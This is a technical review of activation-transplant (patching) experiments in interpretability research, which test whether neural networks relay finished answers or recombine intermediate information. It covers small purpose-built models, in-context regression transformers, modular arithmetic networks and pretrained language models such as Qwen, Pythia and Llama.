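Another control used a second donor in which a third person, Cara, had the football. Inserting only the queries that this donor's message caused led the models to answer with the location stored for Cara in their own memory in 572 of 586 cases, compared with 2 without intervention. The query therefore identifies a particular person. Restoring the queries in the relaying model from the previous comparison recovered none of the original answers, as expected if its answering module did not need to look anything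 up.

AFGW's design may have made the result unusually clean, because the output layer reads the answering module's last lookup directly. He and Wu removed that connection in four matched models. On combinations of facts that never occurred in training, restoring only the last round's queries now brought back 487 of 547 changed answers. Restoring the queries in all three rounds after the first brought back 546. The models still worked by lookup but spread it over several rounds, so testing only the last round would have underestimated it.

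### A channel that the modules ignore

He and Wu also found a trained model whose modules hardly use the channel. In this design, a single module reads all the facts, and the output layer can read the channel. The task is to answer questions about short stories in which people move between places and pick things up. Two models of this kind answered all held-out questions correctly, including those that required finding who held an object and then that person's last location.

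Setting the modules' incoming messages to zero changed none of 2,048 outputs, and neither did substituting donor messages in all four rounds. Zeroing everything the modules received, including a separate signal about the question, still left 2,017 outputs correct. The one module with access to the facts could do both lookups and keep the holder's name in its own state between them.

This test was simpler than the three-way one. With only one memory, there was no second set of facts for the message to combine with, so the donor was the same story with a different question. The result also applies only to messages that the modules receive. The models lost 405 of the 2,048 answers when the output layer's access to the channel was blocked, so they still used the channel to deliver results to the output.

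### A second route between the modules

Real networks usually have more than one path for information. To imitate this, He and Wu added a direct connection between the two fact-reading modules and trained two models with the channel switched off on half of the examples. Each model could then use the new connection when the channel was off.

With the channel zeroed, these models got only 22 and 6 fewer answers right out of 512, so an experimenter relying on this test would have concluded that they barely used it. With its contents replaced by those from another input, they got 96 and 84 fewer right. The models had been trained with a silent channel, but not with misleading messages.

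Transplanting one message changed 76 and 134 outputs to the hybrid answer, compared with 3 and 2 for random changes of the same size. When He and Wu transplanted three successive messages, the numbers rose to 158 and 211. Transplants through the direct connection also produced 171 and 123 hybrid answers. The models therefore split the computation between the routes, and a transplant on one captured only part of it.

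The query tests could not distinguish the direct connection from the channel because both routes fed the same lookup. Restoring the original queries undid nearly all the changes caused by a transplant through either route. The tests locate where a module uses information, but finding out how the information got there requires a separate transplant on each route.

### A check in a pretrained language model

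The final experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a pretrained transformer. The model first answered a question by naming the owner of something. The user's next message gave a register of names and locker codes and asked for the code belonging to the name in the previous answer. He and Wu replaced that name's layer-4 residual-stream vector with the one from a donor run with a different owner. If the model used the donor's name to search the recipient's register, it would produce a hybrid answer, the code listed there for the donor's name.

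Hybrid answers rose from 12 to 71 out of 128, and answers giving the donor's own code rose from 5 to 11. The transplant left 56 outputs unchanged, so its effect was much less complete than in AFGW, partly because the model could get the owner's identity from elsewhere in the conversation. When the experimenters replaced the attention information at the name's position with averages in every layer, the model still answered 69 questions correctly, compared with 100 normally.

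He and Wu ran the equivalent of the query tests on the 72 cases where the transplant changed the output. They recorded how strongly the answer position attended to each earlier position in layers 20–27. Restoring the original attention pattern brought back the original answer in 71 cases, and installing the new pattern by itself reproduced the transplant's output in 71. Both tests succeeded in 70 cases, compared with 2 for random patterns that differed by the same amount.

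These results are evidence that a pretrained model can use a transplanted name to redirect a lookup, but they are a weak test of relay against recombination. The register came after the name, and attention can't reach later tokens, so the transplanted vector could not have contained the donor's code. Recombination was the only way the transplant could produce a sensible new answer.

### What the test requires

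The three-way test requires knowing where in the network the relevant information travels. He and Wu designed that location into AFGW, and in the Qwen experiment they created it by making the model write down a name. In an ordinary language model, an experimenter would first have to find the location, and a poor choice could produce few hybrid answers even if the network recombined the information elsewhere. The query tests also require knowing which component reads the information.

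The experimenter must also be able to calculate the hybrid answer. This is easy when every person has one location and every fact follows a template. It is much harder for a task like summarising an article, where "the donor's topic with the recipient's facts" doesn't determine a single correct output. The calculation also assumes that the network divides the problem in a particular way. If the holder module sent something other than the holder's identity, the result might match none of the three predictions, and the experimenter would have to work out whether the network was using an unexpected algorithm or the transplant had damaged its computation.

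All of the fully controlled results come from small networks that look up two linked facts. The preprint repeats its tests across random initialisations, new facts, worlds with twice as many people and several channel designs, so the results are unlikely to be accidental, but the tests all use closely related tasks and one team's methods. The preprint is also too new to have a record of independent replication. Its strongest result needs little generalisation, though, because the two models trained on different data are a direct counterexample to the idea that a successful standard patch identifies which part of a network computed the answer.

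## Tests of a named algorithm in small transformers

An ordinary transformer has no purpose-built channel like He and Wu's, and it may not compute a given intermediate variable. But if the task is simple enough, researchers can write down the candidate algorithms in full, train a small transformer on the task and look for the variables those algorithms would need. They have often used linear regression for this.

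### Regression inside a prompt

In-context learning is the ability to learn a task from examples in a prompt, without any change to the network's parameters. In the regression version, a prompt lists several inputs x with their outputs y, all generated by one hidden rule, y = w · x. It ends with a new input, the query, whose output the transformer has to predict. Every prompt uses a different weight w, so memorising weights from earlier prompts doesn't help.

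*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) found that a trained transformer was about as accurate as least squares, the standard method, which chooses the weights w with the smallest total squared error on the examples. For inputs with 20 dimensions, least squares is exact after 20 examples, while the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

Two studies that first circulated in 2022 proposed that transformers achieve this by running textbook algorithms. For gradient descent, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, started from a network built by hand. Gradient descent begins with a guess for w and repeatedly moves it a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. A single step from w = 0 gives this prediction:

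prediction = step size × sum over the examples of yᵢ (xᵢ · query)

An attention layer can compute this sum by weighting each output yᵢ by how well its input xᵢ matches the query, then adding the results. This requires linear attention, which omits the usual softmax normalisation.

Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single linear attention layer and compared it with one gradient step on 10,000 new problems. The predictions nearly matched, as did their sensitivity to changes in the query. Different algorithms could produce such a match, so they also compared the parameters. After a simple rescaling, the trained parameters matched the hand-built ones, and averaging the two sets left the error unchanged. This is strong evidence for one linear layer, since the parameters determine the whole computation.

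The evidence for deeper networks is weaker. Networks with several linear layers outperformed the same number of plain gradient steps. To match them, the researchers used a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step, and tuned its constants to fit. Matching a five-layer network required ten extra constants. Averaging the parameters after the simple rescaling also now increased the error.

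Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, studied ordinary transformers with up to 16 layers. They proved that a transformer can carry out a gradient step or update the exact solution to ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights). For trained networks, they mainly compared the networks' predictions with those of known algorithms. One-layer networks came closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Networks with two to four layers best matched ridge regression, and those with eight or more best matched least squares. When the examples contained noise, the best match was ridge regression with the penalty that Bayesian statistics prescribes.

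Akyürek and colleagues also used nonlinear probes to recover the sum of the products xy from about layer 7 of a network and the least-squares weight from about layer 12. Both of their hand-built algorithms would compute the two quantities in that order. They called this evidence preliminary, and they did not change either quantity to see whether the network's prediction changed accordingly. The review *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) nevertheless cites their work as showing that transformers can learn to "implement" the ridge estimator.

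### One answer, several algorithms

A problem with two examples shows why matching predictions can't settle the matter. The examples are (1, 2) and (2, 3), and the penalty is 1, so ridge regression minimises this loss:

½ [(w − 2)² + (2w − 3)² + w²]

The exact solution is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x² plus the penalty, or 8 / (5 + 1) = 1.333.

A Bayesian statistician might assume that w comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that each output contains noise with variance 1. Given these assumptions and the examples, the average value of w, called the posterior mean, is also 8/6. The two formulas are identical, so no prompt could distinguish them. Calling the network "Bayesian" here therefore describes the answer it gives but doesn't specify how it computes that answer.

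Gradient descent takes a different route to the same place. The slope of the loss at w is 6w − 8, so with a step size of 0.1 each step is:

new w = w − 0.1 (6w − 8) = 0.4w + 0.8

The weight starts at 0, becomes 0.8, 1.12 and 1.248 in the first three steps, and converges to 1.333. After eight steps it is 1.332, so gradient descent predicts 3.997 for a query of 3, while the exact formula gives 4.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argued for yet another algorithm, iterative Newton. It avoids division by improving an estimate m of 1/6:

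new m = 2m − 6m²

Starting from m = 0.1 and multiplying each estimate by 8 gives weights of 0.8, 1.12, 1.299 and 1.332. Gradient descent reaches exactly these weights after one, two, four and eight steps. So in this example, the two algorithms pass through the same values at different speeds.

Fu and colleagues trained a separate readout for every layer to measure how fast the predictions improved from layer to layer. The predictions improved by the equivalent of about three Newton iterations per middle layer, and some single layers matched hundreds of gradient steps. This is evidence against the idea that each layer performs one plain gradient step. It is weaker evidence for Newton's method, because other procedures can converge equally fast. Fu and colleagues mention one, a variant of gradient descent that Vladymyrov and colleagues described in 2024.

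The same limit applies to the Bayesian claim in more complicated settings. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, trained transformers on a mixture of two families of regression problems. The predictions closely matched the Bayesian answer, which is an average of the best prediction for each family, weighted by how probable that family is given the examples. Panwar and colleagues conclude that the network doesn't need to recognise the family before it solves the problem. But a network could produce the same average by estimating the probabilities first and then combining the two families' predictions.

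### Unfamiliar problems

Algorithms that give the same outputs on problems like those in training may give different outputs on other problems. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that transformers that predict almost perfectly on their training distribution fail abruptly when that distribution shifts moderately, whereas least squares gets worse gradually or remains exact. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) describes a 12-layer transformer that became unreliable when only the distribution of the target values changed.

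The failure on new targets is the more informative of the two, because gradient descent with a fixed step size can also fail when the inputs grow. Each step in the worked example multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 0.1 × 6 = 0.4. If the inputs were 2 and 4 instead of 1 and 2, the multiplier would be 1 − 0.1 × 21 = −1.1. Every step would then move the weight further from the solution, so a network that had learned gradient descent with that step size would fail too. Changing only the targets leaves the multiplier at 0.4, so gradient descent should still converge.

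*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes another failure after a distribution shift as consistent with memorisation rather than an algorithm. The networks can't be relying on memorised individual prompts, since they solve new prompts from the training distribution. Alternatively, they might follow an algorithm's steps accurately only for numbers of the size used in training.

*Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) trained a linear transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly before answering. Training with more repetitions moved its solution towards general-purpose gradient descent and improved its answers on unfamiliar problems, even though its error on familiar problems was already zero.

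### What a transplanted weight would show

A late transplant can't help here because it moves only the finished prediction. Suppose the donor's examples are (1, 4) and (2, 6), with outputs twice the recipient's, and its query is 1. After three gradient steps, the donor's weight is 2.496, so it predicts 2.496. The recipient's weight is 1.248, so it predicts 3.744 for its query of 3. Transplanting the donor's prediction makes the recipient output 2.496.

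If the network stores the weight separately, transplanting the weight gives a different result. The recipient applies the transplanted weight to its own query, and any remaining steps adjust that weight back towards fitting the recipient's own examples.

| Transplant after | Weight inserted | Final weight | Prediction for a query of 3 | Share of the inserted difference that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
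| step 1 | 1.6 | 1.376 | 4.128 | 16% |
| step 2 | 2.24 | 1.696 | 5.088 | 40% |
| step 3 | 2.496 | 2.496 | 7.488 | 100% |

Each remaining step multiplies the transplant's influence by 0.4. A network that uses the exact formula has no half-finished weight to transplant. It computes the sum of the products, which is 16 for the donor, and transplanting that sum would give 16/6 = 2.667 with no later correction. In a network that runs Newton's method, m depends only on the inputs, which are the same for donor and recipient, so transplanting m would change nothing.

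These predictions also depend on how a network stores its progress. In the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, each layer reduces the examples' outputs to the part that earlier steps have not explained, and adds a contribution to a running prediction at the query. No token holds w. Their loss has no penalty, so for the recipient's examples and a query of 3, three steps contribute 2.4, 1.2 and 0.6, a total of 4.2. A donor with doubled outputs and the same query has a running prediction of 4.8 after its first step. If an experimenter transplants only that number, the recipient still adds 1.2 and 0.6 and predicts 6.6, so the whole inserted difference of 2.4 remains in the final prediction.

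A network that stored the weight would predict 4.8 after the equivalent transplant, because its later steps would respond to the new weight. Since both networks would be running gradient descent, a transplant whose effect fails to shrink is evidence against gradient descent with a stored weight, but not against gradient descent in general.

### Overwriting the weight in trained networks

In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) trained 25 small transformers, with one to five layers, on noiseless problems of the form y = wx, and tested whether the networks use an internal representation of the weight w. For each network, they fitted a map that predicts the internal state from w and w², and used it to rewrite the state as if w were 0.5. They then divided the network's prediction by its query to find the weight it appeared to be using.

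The intervention succeeded in four networks, partly succeeded in five, and failed in the other 16. In networks that seemed to store the square of w, the apparent weights included both 0.5 and −0.5, which have the same square.

In the four successes, the network combined an inserted weight w with its own query, so the edit did more than replace a finished answer. This is good evidence that these networks use w, but it doesn't identify how they compute it, because gradient descent, least squares and dividing y by x all lead to the same value when the data has no noise.

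Some of the failures may come from networks that never compute w. Kantamneni and colleagues give an alternative method for a prompt with one example. Suppose the example is (2, 6) and the query is 4. A network can divide 6 by 2 to get the weight w = 3, then multiply by 4 to get 12. It can also get 12 without computing w, by dividing 4 by 2 to find that the query is twice the example's input, then doubling the 6.

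The edit may also have missed the part of the state that the network uses. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) shows how this happens with ordinary least-squares probes. In a toy transformer and in Llama-2-7B, these probes predicted the feature well but tended to pick directions along which the activations vary little, and changing the activations along those directions had no useful effect. Probes with a suitable penalty found directions along which edits did work. Kantamneni and colleagues fitted their map the other way round, from the weight to the state, so this result doesn't directly explain their failures. A similar mismatch could still have caused some of them.

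To test an algorithm, an edit also has to leave the network some computation to perform. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) removed a probe's direction from the internal states of small transformers and sent the altered states straight to the output layer, without rerunning the layers in between. This test can show that the output layer is sensitive to that direction, but not that the network computes with a stack.

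Some newer networks write out their estimates of w. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) trains a transformer to output the weight, with successive gradient steps as its written reasoning. An experimenter could replace one of these estimates and check whether the effect shrinks as predicted. *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026) concerns a faster variant of gradient descent in which each step carries over part of the previous update, so the effect would not shrink by a constant factor.

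A network may also use more than one method. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) presents a hand-built transformer that uses layer normalisation to compute the least-squares answer. A trained network mainly used the same method, but a second mechanism improved the fit. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) found two mechanisms, with separate circuits, at neighbouring positions. Their transformers predicted several interrupted number sequences, each following its own linear rule and marked by a label. When a sequence resumed, the network used the label to predict the first number. To predict the second, it relied mostly on the number it had just seen.

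### Base digits

*Represented Is Not Computed*, by Ishita Darade and Sushrut Thorat, tests a candidate algorithm with more steps. The transformer receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and has to give the digit at that position when N is written in base B. Positions count from 0 at the right. The formula is:

answer = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod B" means the remainder after division by B. For N = 345, B = 10 and D = 1, the quotient is 34.5, which rounds down to 34, and dividing 34 by 10 leaves a remainder of 4. The formula suggests an algorithm that computes B^D, then the quotient, and then the remainder.

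Darade and Thorat trained three 10-layer networks, which correctly answered 99.83% of questions on combinations of N and B that were absent from their training data. Linear probes then appeared to confirm the algorithm. At the token for D, the probes recovered B^D almost perfectly in the first layers and accounted for 96% of the variation in the quotient (R² = 0.96). A linear model that used only N, B and D accounted for just half of that variation. The final answer became readable later, at the output positions.

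But probes could read much of this information before training, sometimes recovering the intermediate quantities from networks with random parameters nearly as well as from trained ones. Training can't have created a step of the algorithm that a probe already finds in an untrained network.

Darade and Thorat next blocked the output positions from reading the token for D. Blocking this in every layer reduced accuracy to 32%. Blocking it only in layers 2 to 9 left accuracy at 91%, but also blocking it in layer 1 reduced accuracy to 35%. The output positions therefore depended mostly on reading D's token early, although the probes recovered the quotient best from a slightly later state.

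The decisive test applied the transplant described earlier to the whole route from D's token to the output positions, using donors that differed in one input at a time. In attention, a token's key determines how strongly other positions attend to it, and its value is the information they receive. In every layer, the experimenters replaced the key and value of D's token with a donor's, but only for the output positions. They changed nothing else in the recipient.

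| Donor differs from the recipient in | Recipient's answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N only | 100% | 0% |
| B only | 100% | 0% |
| D only | 0% | 99.84% |

The reasoning that ruled out a finished answer on this route also rules out the quotient. If the donor had N = 678 instead of 345, its rounded quotient would be 67, and the recipient would answer 7. If the donor had B = 20, its rounded quotient would be 17, and a recipient that took the remainder in its own base would also answer 7, which is neither its original 4 nor the donor's 17. Darade and Thorat counted only donor and recipient answers, but they can't have missed any hybrid answers, because the recipient kept its original answer every time.

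The order of the prompt makes this result stronger. D comes after N and B, and positions can't attend to later ones, so no position before D can contain information about which digit to output. Any quantity that combines D with N or B must therefore be computed at D's token or at the output positions. The transplant rules out D's token as the source of any such quantity the network uses. If the network uses B^D or the quotient, it must compute them at the output positions.

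A search for a smaller set of attention connections that could still do the task gave a similar result. The search kept about a fifth of the candidate connections, with an accuracy of 93.40%. Information about N, B and D mostly travelled separately and was combined at the output. Other sets of connections might also be sufficient.

Darade and Thorat did not work out what happens at the output positions, and they say the network may still carry out the formula there. They refuted only a more specific account, in which D's token computes the intermediate quantities and passes them on. A 5-layer network gave the same pattern, but all the networks handled only numbers below 1,000 and bases up to 30.

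### Clocks and pizzas

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so 7 + 8 gives 3 on a 12-hour dial. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) summarises how Nanda and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a small transformer that had learned this task from 30% of all pairs and solved the rest perfectly. The network turns each number into an angle and adds by rotating. On the dial, 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. The angles add up to 450°, a full turn plus 90°, which is the position of 3. The network does this at several frequencies in parallel and outputs the answer that best fits all of them.

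*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) credits Zhong and colleagues (2023) with naming this method the clock and finding a second one, the pizza. The pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. For 7 and 8, the midpoint lies in the direction of 225°. For 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, it lies in the direction of 45°, on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the sum. The signal weakens as the two positions get further apart, because the midpoint moves closer to the centre. The clock's rotation doesn't have this weakness. As with the two digit-adding networks, a late transplant between a clock network and a pizza network could succeed even though their algorithms differ.

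Later work has questioned how different the two methods are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of one algorithm based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders when divided by several other numbers. Groups of neurons in both kinds of network respond to roughly evenly spaced numbers. With a modulus of 59, for example, a neuron in one group that responds strongly to a number also responds to those 4 above and 4 below it. Each group narrows down the answer, and the output combines the groups' results. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) likewise describes transformers with learned attention only as "claimed to learn" clocks, and those with constant attention as "claimed to learn" pizzas.

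Clock and pizza can thus differ in their individual operations yet be the same algorithm in a more abstract description. The choice of coordinates can also make the same algorithm look different. An earlier study had found that networks use all frequencies for modular multiplication, whereas they use only a few for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* attributes this to how the earlier study ordered the numbers. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 and 6 are the second and third powers of 3, so their product is the fifth power, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers therefore amounts to adding their exponents, which the clock algorithm can do.

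## Transplants inside pretrained language models

Researchers can't list every algorithm a pretrained language model might use, though they could for a small regression network. They can still choose prompts for which relaying and recombining predict different words, then repeat the transplant layer by layer to see which word the model outputs.

### A question moved into another text

Variengien and Winsor ran a broad set of experiments of this kind in 2023. They built 15 tasks in which a model has to retrieve a word from its prompt, in areas such as question answering, translation and computer code, and tested 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt combines a context, such as a story, with a request, such as a question about the story. Within a task, every request makes sense for every context, so applying the donor's request to the recipient's context always gives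 a hybrid answer.

Suppose the donor's story takes place in Valencia and the question asks for the city. The recipient's story is about Bob in Paris, and the question asks for the main character. The experimenters replaced the residual-stream vector at the last token, one layer at a time. Pythia-2.8b gave three kinds of answer:

| Layer of the transplant | Answer | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| before 13 | the recipient's own | Bob |
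| 15–16 | the donor's question, answered from the recipient's story | Paris |
| after 27 | the donor's own | Valencia |

When the vector was transplanted at layers 15–16, the model gave the hybrid answer as reliably as it normally answers questions. The donor run never processed the recipient's story, so the transplanted vector can't have contained "Paris". It contained a representation of the question, which the later layers used to search the recipient's story, the only one that attention could reach. When the vector was transplanted after layer 27, the recipient run output the word that the donor run had found.

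The hybrid answer appeared abruptly between layers 14 and 15. Variengien and Winsor suspect that the model works out the request over several layers at the question's own tokens, then copies the result to the last position. If so, the sweep shows the layer at which the request reaches the last position, not the layers at which the model forms it. The transplant also worked across prompt layouts, with the question before the story in one prompt and after it in the other.

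The study's best-known figure, 98 of 106, counts pairs of a model and a task, not individual transplants. Variengien and Winsor included only pairs in which the model was more than 70% accurate before any transplant. For each pair, they averaged the probability of the hybrid answer over 100 transplants at every layer and took the layer with the highest average. The pair counted as a success if that average was at least 70% of the probability the model normally gives the correct answer. A model that normally gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 would therefore pass with 0.42. The experimenters also drew donors and recipients at random, so some had the same question. In those cases the hybrid answer is identical to the recipient's own, which raises the score without any recombination. The accuracy results for Pythia-2.8b avoid this problem because they are scaled so that answering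 a random question scores zero. In the version they published in 2025, Variengien and Winsor repeat the 98 of 106 figure and note that the effect seemed absent in large models on a simple pattern-copying task.

A practical test gives further evidence of recombination. The experimenters added a distracting text to each story, which cut Pythia-12b's accuracy to 15.5%. Transplanting the last token's vector from a single prompt that a person had checked raised accuracy to 97.5%. The donor's city was never a possible answer in the test set, so a transplant that only relayed the donor's answer would have scored zero.

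The division between finding the request and then searching the text is less clear inside the layers. In Pythia-2.8b, the attention heads that fetched the answer varied with the answer. One head contributed directly when the city was Cusco but hardly at all for other cities. "Search the text for the requested item" therefore describes the late layers' combined behavior, but no fixed set of heads carries out that step.

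### Pointers and addresses

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, examined what such a middle-layer state contains. Their main model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, read short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then answered a question about what one character believes a container holds.

They propose that the model uses a lookback, which places two copies of a reference at different tokens. One copy, the address, sits beside a piece of information earlier in the text. The other, the pointer, sits at the token where that information will be used. Attention matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the information. In these stories, the references are ordering IDs, which mark whether a character, container or drink came first or second. A lookback suits a network that processes a story before it reaches the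 question, because the network can store the details without computing an answer to every possible question.

In the recipient's story, beer comes first and coffee second, and the correct answer is coffee. The donor's story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, so its answer is the first drink, tea. Prakash and colleagues transplanted the vector at the final colon, just before the model's answer. Transplants at layers 34–52 changed the answer to beer. At those layers, the vector carried a pointer to the first drink, which the recipient used to retrieve beer from its own story. With transplants after layer 56, the model answered tea in all 80 cases.

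The recipient's story contains only two drinks, which weakens the test, because "beer" would be the natural alternative if the transplant merely suppressed "coffee". Random damage is unlikely to produce the same switch across almost 20 layers, but a story with more drinks would test the explanation better.

Two further experiments show why a transplant may have no effect even when it changes information the network uses. Exchanging the ordering IDs at the character and container tokens changes both the addresses and the pointers, so they still match and the answer should stay the same. If the experimenters also hold the vectors at the drink tokens fixed, the old addresses stay in place and the new pointers lead to the other drink. The model did give the other drink when the experimenters made this combined change at layers 20–34.

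The other experiment used stories with a sentence about whether one character can see the other. Changing "cannot" to "can" should turn the answer from "unknown" into the name of a drink. Transplanting the vectors of that sentence changed the answer this way at layers 10–23, and transplanting the vectors of the question and answer tokens did so after layer 31. Neither transplant worked in between. Making both transplants at once worked from layer 10 onwards. Prakash and colleagues conclude that each transplant alone had replaced only the address or the pointer, so the two no longer matched. Testing just one set of tokens across the layers would have suggested that the information disappeared for several layers.

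### Longer lists and mixed mechanisms

An ordering ID is enough to tell two drinks apart. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested whether models also rely on order in longer lists. They studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and designed transplants that distinguish three ways of finding an item.

In their example, the recipient's prompt states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. In the donor's prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The result of transplanting the last token's vector depends on what that vector contains:

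| Content of the vector | Recipient's new answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| the position "second" | jam | Joe and jam come second in the recipient's list |
| the name "Ann" | ale | Ann loves ale in the recipient's list |
| a pointer to the word "pie" | pie | "pie" also occurs in the recipient's list |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. With 20 groups of items in a list, Gemma-2-2b-it relied almost entirely on position for the first and last groups. In the middle of the list, the positional mechanism explained only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers were items near the predicted position, as if the model encoded position only roughly, and the lexical or reflexive mechanism often explained the rest.

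The model mainly used the name when the question asked for the last item in a group, but used the pointer when the question asked for the first. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so in "Tim loves tea", no information about tea can reach the token "Tim". To answer "Who loves tea?", the model therefore can't search for a "Tim" token marked with tea, and must already have formed a pointer to Tim at a later token.

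Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three mechanisms in a formula that scores every item i in the list:

score(i) = position term + name term + pointer term

The position term is a bell curve centred on the transplanted position, and each of the other terms adds a bonus to a single item. The researchers fitted the weights to some of their transplants and compared the formula's predictions with the rest. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the formula averaged 0.95 for Gemma-2-2b-it on one task. A formula in which position alone determined the answer averaged 0.44, slightly worse than assigning every item the same probability. "The model looks items up by position" therefore describes the model well at the ends of a long list but poorly in the middle.

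One of the three predictions again fails to distinguish a pointer from a relay, because "pie" is both the word the pointer leads to and the donor's answer. The researchers therefore changed the donor's prompt so that Ann loves cod, which the recipient's prompt doesn't mention. A relay should still produce "cod", but a pointer to "cod" would have no word to retrieve.

At the last layer before Gemma-2-2b-it retrieves its answer, the transplant no longer produced the donor's answer, but one layer later it did. The later result suggests that the earlier transplant didn't fail because the model generally avoids words absent from its prompt. If the layers after the later transplant had that tendency, they would have blocked "cod" there too. The single layer between the two transplants could still have suppressed the word, but the simpler explanation is that this layer turns the pointer into a word.

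### A transplant without a hybrid answer

The sentiment experiment by Gupta and colleagues follows the same general pattern, in which the model gives the recipient's kind of answer after early transplants and the donor's kind after late ones. They interpret this as evidence that the model first collects the permitted options and then chooses between them. They report similar results in other models.

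Their sweep has no middle range with a recognisable hybrid answer, perhaps because of the choice of prompts. A donor's request for a city applies naturally to another story, but a request to call a text positive or negative has no clear answer when the text is a multiple-choice question about, say, chemistry. If the recipient outputs "positive", it may have output the donor's answer, or received only the request and applied it to the multiple-choice question. Recipient prompts with an obvious sentiment opposite to the donor's would distinguish these explanations.

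### A head that repairs but doesn't transfer

All of these experiments replaced whole residual-stream vectors, but researchers often make claims about smaller components, such as a single attention head that supposedly selects which operation to perform. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, by Philip Quirke, tests such claims with four kinds of evidence: whether removing the head damages the behaviour, whether a probe can read the task from the head's activation, whether putting the original activation back repairs the damage, and whether moving the activation into another prompt makes the model perform the donor's operation.

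In one case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct added and subtracted clock times. Removing the five attention heads that mattered most reduced the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats, dividing its probability by about 6.5. On other kinds of task, removing them reduced it by at most 0.486 nats. Restoring the leading head's activation at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired 6%. The head evidently did something useful while the model processed the prompt.

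Quirke then moved the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the donor's answer by 1.209 nats, making that answer about 3.4 times as probable. A control activation, from a prompt with subtraction in a different form, raised the log-probability by 1.338 nats, so the first increase is not evidence that the transplant transferred addition. Other candidate answers became more probable too, and Quirke concludes that the head carried broad information about the prompt.

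Quirke reports eight heads or sets of heads, in three models, that repaired most of the damage when restored at the prompt's tokens, but none passed the transfer test. In some cases the transplant had almost no effect. For example, restoring one set of heads in Mistral repaired 0.98 of the damage on date problems, but transplanting it changed the score of the donor's answer by only −0.006.

To check that the negative result didn't simply reflect a method unable to detect success, Quirke tried the method on two states known to be transferable. One was a function vector, an averaged state that makes a model perform a task. Adding it to prompts that didn't specify the task raised Qwen's success rate on comparisons from 0.267 to 0.800. The other was in a small transformer trained to add and subtract digits. Quirke trained three copies, and one developed a compact state that carried the choice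 of operation. Adding the corresponding direction to its activations raised the rate at which it switched operations from 0.04 to 0.94, compared with 0.33 for the strongest random control. The other two copies had no such strong state, so Quirke could not use them to test the method.

The main experiments moved an attention head's activation in a pretrained model whose prompt explicitly requests something else, and neither control did this. The full set of transfer tests covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task family, and Quirke doesn't claim that transferable states are absent elsewhere. In an extension to problems such as (a + b) × c, no answers switched in 32 attempts in either direction, but the intervention had hardly any effect in one direction.

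The results are compatible with Variengien and Winsor's. If several heads and MLPs carry the request together, moving the whole vector at the last token will transfer it, but moving one head will leave most of the recipient's own request in place.

### Ten examples moved into a prompt with one

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, by Melissa Wessel, moves several groups of heads at once. The prompts contain groups of unrelated words arranged by an abstract rule, and the model has to complete the last group. Under the ABA rule, the third word repeats the first, and under ABB it repeats the second.

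The proposed circuit has three stages. Abstraction heads represent the words' roles, induction heads work out which role comes next, and retrieval heads fetch the word that fills it. Gemma 2-2B completes 17% of ABA prompts correctly after one example and 99% after ten. Wessel took the heads' activations from a ten-example prompt and put them into a one-example prompt, with these results for the ABA rule:

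| Heads transplanted | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| none | 17% |
| random heads outside the circuit | 9% |
| induction heads, donor with different words | 54% |
| retrieval heads | 67% |
| induction heads, donor with matching words | 71% |
| all three stages | 88% |

The matching donor ends with the same words as the recipient, so its answer is also the recipient's correct answer. The recipient would therefore output the same word whether the transplant relayed the donor's answer or the recipient used the rule. Wessel argues that the recipient was computing with the rule, because injecting the donor's answer alone should have reached the donor's 99% rather than 88%.

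The argument doesn't work, because an incomplete relay would leave a gap too. The transplant replaced only selected heads, and the rest of the recipient still favoured the answers it gives after one example. Wessel also explains the gap differently, saying that the selection method probably missed some heads that support both rules.

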